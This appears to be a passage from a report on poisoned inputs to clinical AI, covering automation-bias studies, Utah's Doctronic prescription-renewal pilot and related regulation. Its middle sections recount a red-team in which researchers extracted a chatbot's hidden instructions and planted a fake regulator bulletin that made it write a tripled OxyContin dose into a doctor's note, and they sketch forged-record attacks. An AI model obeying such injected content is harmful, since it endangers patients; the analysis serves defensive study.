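A clinician can check things that aren't in the record. In the Covid-19 case, a doctor could look at the X-ray or examine the patient. In the penicillin case, a doctor could ask the patient what happened when she last took the drug. Sign-off also delays the effect of the agent's mistake on the patient, and someone else might notice the mistake in the meantime.

Reviewers catch many ordinary errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Many such errors probably look wrong on the page, and a doctor who was in the room may remember what the patient said. The paper also warns that omissions are harder to spot. A plausible falsehood would be even harder to spot for a reviewer who didn't write the original entry.

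Doctors did worse with messages to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians missed on average two thirds of the AI drafts that contained errors. If they missed the same share of altered Covid-19 reports, the success rate of attacks on the diagnosis through encounter fields would fall from 73 to about 49 percent. (The tasks are quite different, so this is only a rough illustration.)

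People also tend to accept a computer's advice when other information contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The radiologists had the image in front of them, so they could have checked the suggestion without opening another record. But the researchers gave ten correct suggestions to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the study measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often a real product gives it.

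Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course worked through six fictional cases with the option to consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

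Warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a coloured rating of each answer, averaged from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. If the chart were falsified, the three models might well rate the bad advice highly, which could make the doctor less careful than having no rating.

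*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help. A doctor given a finished report with an approval button under it has to look for the evidence, which makes the report hard to check. Showing Covid-Net's own result beside the diagnosis, or the missing test beside a withdrawn allergy, would give the doctor something specific to check before signing.

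## Utah's AI prescription renewals and the rules on poisoned inputs

Utah has allowed Doctronic, a New York telehealth company, to phase out the clinician's signature on some prescriptions. Since the start of 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew routine prescriptions through the company's AI system as part of a pilot. In the pilot's first weeks, security researchers manipulated Doctronic's separate public chatbot into recommending a tripled opioid dose in a note meant for a doctor.

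American law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's commerce department, can waive state rules for a company that tests a product under agreed conditions, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox.

### What the renewal system can do

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the process from the patient's side. The patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. The system checks her dispensing record from Surescripts, a network that holds data on filled prescriptions. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

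According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) adds that the formulary, or list of permitted drugs, leaves out injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list before launch, and several more drugs came off it on their advice.

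In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said the software also compares doses with outside clinical databases, checks for drug interactions and sends anything unusual to a doctor.

Doctors' oversight decreases over three phases. In the first, a doctor must approve the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they reach the pharmacy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctors then review the next 1,000 after the pharmacy has received them. In the last phase, they review only 5 to 10 percent, as The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) reports. Doctronic employs the reviewing doctors.

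These limits protect patients better than those in Kearns's report-writing application, where the agent could still write a false diagnosis. The renewal system can only renew a drug at its existing dose, decline, or refer the request to a doctor. The falsely withdrawn penicillin allergy couldn't lead it to prescribe penicillin for an infection, because short-course antibiotics aren't on the list.

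An attacker could still try to make the system continue a drug that the patient should have stopped, or refuse one that she needs. Continuing apixaban, a blood thinner on the formulary, can make a bleed fatal, and suddenly stopping it can raise her risk of a stroke.

The patient can also give false answers, as she could to a doctor. Anyone else would need access to her account or a way to falsify her dispensing record, which is probably harder than adding a sentence to a clinical note.

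### A forged bulletin and a tripled dose

On 9 January 2026, Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI, examined Doctronic's public chatbot, which discusses symptoms with users and can refer them to Doctronic's doctors. Mindgard published its account on 3 March as *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*.

The researchers first got the chatbot to reveal its roughly 60 pages of hidden instructions and to accept additions to them. A model's training data doesn't cover events after a certain date, and the researchers exploited this gap by giving the chatbot a bulletin from an invented regulator. The bulletin set the standard starting dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid, at 30 milligrams every 12 hours. The chatbot adopted this dose, which Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* describes as three times the typical dose for most adults.

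Next, a researcher posed as a man with chronic back pain, asked for the standard dose and requested an appointment with a doctor. The chatbot wrote a SOAP note, a common clinical summary of a patient's complaint, the findings, the assessment and the plan. The plan was to start him on 30 milligrams every 12 hours. Doctronic sends these notes to the doctor before the visit, and appointments can be available within 10 to 15 minutes, which can leave little time to read the notes closely.

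Mindgard used its own test accounts and didn't request or obtain any drugs. The test therefore shows that a false dose could get into the note, but not that a doctor would have prescribed it. Mindgard published examples but no attack success rate, so it isn't clear how reliably the method worked.

### How one user's message misleads the next reader

The researchers typed the bulletin into their own chat, so this began as a direct injection. A false answer in that chat is a limited problem because the user already knows it is false. The note is more serious because someone else reads it.

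The note is a poisoned input for the doctor because the dose came from the patient but looks like the system's recommendation. A doctor who heard a patient ask for three times the usual amount of OxyContin would be suspicious, but this patient had only asked for the standard dose. If a clinic saved the note in its EHR, an agent that later summarised the chart could repeat the dose without receiving the forged bulletin.

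Mindgard's researchers also claim that the system stores the note and adds it, as medical history, to the chatbot's instructions in the user's later chats. They say that the tripled dose was still there in a new chat, and that a user could hide its source by deleting the original conversation. If so, this is a form of memory poisoning. It affects far fewer people than the attacks on EHRAgent's shared memory, because the note returns only in the same user's chats. A relative who used the same account might still be misled.

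Pavelle told MedCity News that Mindgard had shown only what a chatbot can be made to write within a single session, and that the text changed nothing for other users. Mindgard claims that the note carried over, which conflicts with his first point, and an independent test would be needed to settle the disagreement. Its findings are consistent with his second point, since its researchers say they didn't alter the underlying knowledge base.

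### What the replies settle

Doctronic's main answer is that Mindgard tested the wrong system. Pavelle said the Utah system is structurally different because it gets the patient's medication list from her records, not from the conversation. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also said the findings don't reflect the system used in the pilot.

If that description is accurate, the attack couldn't have produced a renewal of OxyContin. The pilot excludes controlled drugs, and the system can't raise a dose. Pavelle said it was "absolutely impossible" for the chatbot to change the code that enforces the formulary. Enforcing limits in code that the model can't change is a sound design, because the limits hold even when someone has completely misled the model.

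The attack would probably have failed outside the pilot too. Pavelle told Axios that a licensed physician reviews every prescription in the company's nationwide service, and that all its programmes exclude controlled substances, whatever is written in a note. Mindgard concedes that doctors couldn't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person. Its researchers argue that the same method would work with any medication. That is plausible, but OxyContin is the only prescription drug whose dose they changed in the published examples. A doctor would also be more likely to notice a tripled opioid dose than a moderately high dose of a less familiar drug.

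The evidence about the pilot system itself comes mostly from the company and the state. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his organisation couldn't prove or disprove that a separate system existed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that third-party red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system) identified potential vulnerabilities. The office's own review found that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", which leaves open how they would perform against an attacker.

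Pavelle also doubted that there was much of a black market for statins. That is a fair point about patients trying to obtain drugs, but someone trying to harm a patient wouldn't need a drug with resale value.

Doctronic's handling of the warning was less reassuring than its technical reply. Mindgard sent its findings on 23 January, and the company's support system closed the case. The researchers wrote to say that the flaws were still there, and the system closed the case again.

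### Opening the system to health records

Doctors have criticised the pilot because the system has access to too little patient information. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, they say they found nothing in the public materials to show that it can read laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see".

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agrees in its May memorandum that access to the patient's electronic health record would help. A dispensing record shows that a pharmacy filled a prescription, but a discharge summary may show that a hospital doctor has since stopped the drug. The Office considered requiring this access, encouraging it, or leaving the pilot unchanged.

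The Office recommended that, on a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic ask her to let it retrieve her records through an exchange network, or offer her a free telehealth appointment. If she declined, Doctronic would record why. The Office was reluctant to require patients to accept because that would shut out some who have no regular doctor, a group that one estimate puts at 22.1 percent of Utah adults. It also pointed out that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone.

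The Office argues that access to records would add only modest safety because the formulary already excludes the drugs for which laboratory data matter most. That is hard to reconcile with its proposal, in the same memorandum, that Doctronic should have current laboratory values before renewing apixaban and two other drugs that reduce clotting, and a recent blood test before renewing the diuretic chlorthalidone. The Office also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the formulary.

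The Office doesn't discuss the security of the new connection. A dispensing record consists mostly of coded entries about drugs that pharmacies supplied. An EHR would add free-text notes from outside clinics, which are easier to falsify. Someone could forge a note saying that a patient's stomach bleeding was a false alarm and that she should keep taking apixaban. A system that used only the dispensing record wouldn't receive this note, but it would also have no information about the bleeding.

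Giving the system access to records is probably still worthwhile, because missing information is much more common than forged notes. The company could reduce the new risk by letting outside notes block a renewal or send it to a doctor, but not clear a renewal that another check had stopped. An attacker could still delay a patient's medicine, which can also do harm, but a doctor would at least see the case. Nobody seems to have proposed this rule for the pilot, and it would need testing, since frequent false alarms could overwhelm the doctors.

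### What the pilot's results can reveal

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In cases where Doctronic's system and its doctors disagreed, the company rated the risk from none to minor-to-moderate.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and in April a majority of its members asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, arguing that a physician was still reviewing every refill, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The head of the AI office also told the board that individual physicians couldn't opt out, since the decision was the patient's. A renewal doesn't depend on the approval of the doctor who first prescribed the drug, even though that doctor may know best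 whether the patient should still be taking it.

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. By November the state had kept the pilot going but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The agreement runs for up to a year and the state can extend it for another, according to Fox 13's January report, *Utah launches state-approved AI program to handle prescription refills*. A decision on the extension is therefore due soon.

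The latest figures cover January to September. Nonalgorithmic, citing an October report by the broadcaster KUER, gives 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. If the threshold of 250 counts completed renewals, at most two classes of medicine could have reached it by then. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns after two physicians both disagreed with the AI. An error rate can't be calculated from these without the number of renewals the physicians reviewed. The company reports 97 percent agreement with doctors and no adverse events, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the results.

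None of these measures would reliably detect a poisoned input. If someone had falsified a patient's record, the AI and the doctor might both rely on the false entry and agree to renew the drug. That case would count towards the 97 percent. An adverse event report shows that a patient was harmed, but not that anyone had tampered with her record. The lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried an attack, and there have been few renewals anyway.

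An attack might also be difficult to investigate. According to the JAMA Internal Medicine article, the state's agreement relieves Doctronic of the usual duty to keep and provide each patient's medical record. Investigators would need some record of what the system had read, and it isn't clear from this how much they would have.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. The College reasonably argues that agreement between the AI and doctors doesn't prove safety by itself, and that doctors may trust the AI's recommendations too much. It also asks for tests on representative groups of patients. These would improve on the company's figures but provide little evidence about attacks, because a system that does well with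 thousands of honest patients could still fail with a dishonest one.

Utah has approved more pilots. In October it announced one by August AI, which will also renew existing prescriptions. It will start with about 148 drugs and have better integration with health records, according to Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Another company, Nolla Health, can issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels based on photographs and the patient's answers. Before doctors' review can be reduced, Nolla must reach 95 percent agreement with doctors and miss no case that its rules require it to stop, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Neither benchmark measures resistance to attack. The state has also set up a network of outside evaluators, who could add such tests.

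### American rules for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In January 2026 it said the Doctronic pilot fell outside its purview, and by July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can't exempt a company from federal law. Holland & Knight notes that the agreements for the three newer pilots suspend only state enforcement, so the FDA could still decide that such a system is a device.

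If it did, several rules would apply. Since 2023, federal law has required companies that seek approval for internet-connected devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the threats that companies should consider. It also lists model evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to make the model give a wrong answer. A poisoned discharge summary is closer to model evasion, since both attacks happen while the device is in use. But companies don't have to follow FDA guidance.

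The security rule under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, separately requires hospitals to protect electronic health information from improper alteration. This covers the forged statement about the penicillin allergy in the other hospital's system, where it originated, but doesn't require the receiving hospital's agent to check whether the statement is true.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned components such as pre-trained models, and inputs designed to cause errors.

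A discharge summary with hidden instructions would probably count as such an input. A false allergy statement is harder to classify because, although it is designed to produce the wrong prescription, the model might reason correctly from a record that is wrong. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes a patient who plants false information through her own account. Regulators or courts will have to decide how far the article extends.

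These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in regulated products, which generally include medical devices.

### Advice from security agencies and OWASP

In 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand published guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to a summary by Ferrum Health, a company that sells oversight software for clinical AI, the guidance advises organisations to give each agent only the permissions it needs, monitor it while it works, and require human approval for actions with serious consequences. These measures address agents already in use, but they are only recommendations, and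 they would do more against out-of-task effects than in-task ones.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, addresses poisoned inputs most directly. Its December 2025 list of the top ten risks for agentic applications includes memory and context poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent stores or retrieves and so influences its later decisions. The attacks on EHRAgent's memory and Mindgard's claim about the stored note both fall into this category. OWASP has no legal authority, but a hospital can require a vendor by contract to test for the risks on its list.

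| Rule or advice | Does it bind? | Poisoned inputs after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| US law on connected devices | Yes, if the product is a device that needs FDA approval | Requires a plan for security flaws found after release |
| FDA guidance on devices | No | Recommends security testing; the 2025 draft on AI covers crafted inputs |
| HIPAA security rule | Yes, for hospitals and other covered organisations | Protects records from improper alteration, but doesn't address what agents do with them |
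| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Yes, for high-risk systems, once the postponed duties apply | Covers inputs designed to make a model err; unclear for plausible falsehoods |
| Joint guidance on agentic AI | No | Advises limited permissions, monitoring and human approval |
| OWASP list for agents | Only if a contract includes it | Names the poisoning of memory and context as a risk |

### Is adversarial testing required?

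Abtahi and colleagues argue that regulation doesn't require adversarial testing, or deliberately attacking a system to see how it fails. This is largely true for medical AI in the United States. The FDA recommends security testing and mentions attacks on AI, but no binding rule requires a company to test a clinical agent with poisoned records before hospitals use it.

The claim is too broad for Europe, where Article 55 of the AI Act has explicitly required adversarial testing since August 2025. That article covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, though, not companies that build clinical agents from them. A developer can test whether its model obeys commands hidden in a document, but it can't check which outside notes a particular hospital's agent will read or what orders it can place. Article 15(5) will apply to the clinical system itself. It doesn't prescribe a particular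 test, but a company would find it hard to show that its measures work without trying some attacks.

Utah wouldn't need a new law to require such tests, because the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can already demand changes to the pilot if it observes risks. Before doctors stop reviewing each renewal, the office could have an outside team attack the system that handles the prescriptions and publish the results. If Doctronic's software starts to read patients' health records, the tests should include forged notes as well as hostile messages from the patient.
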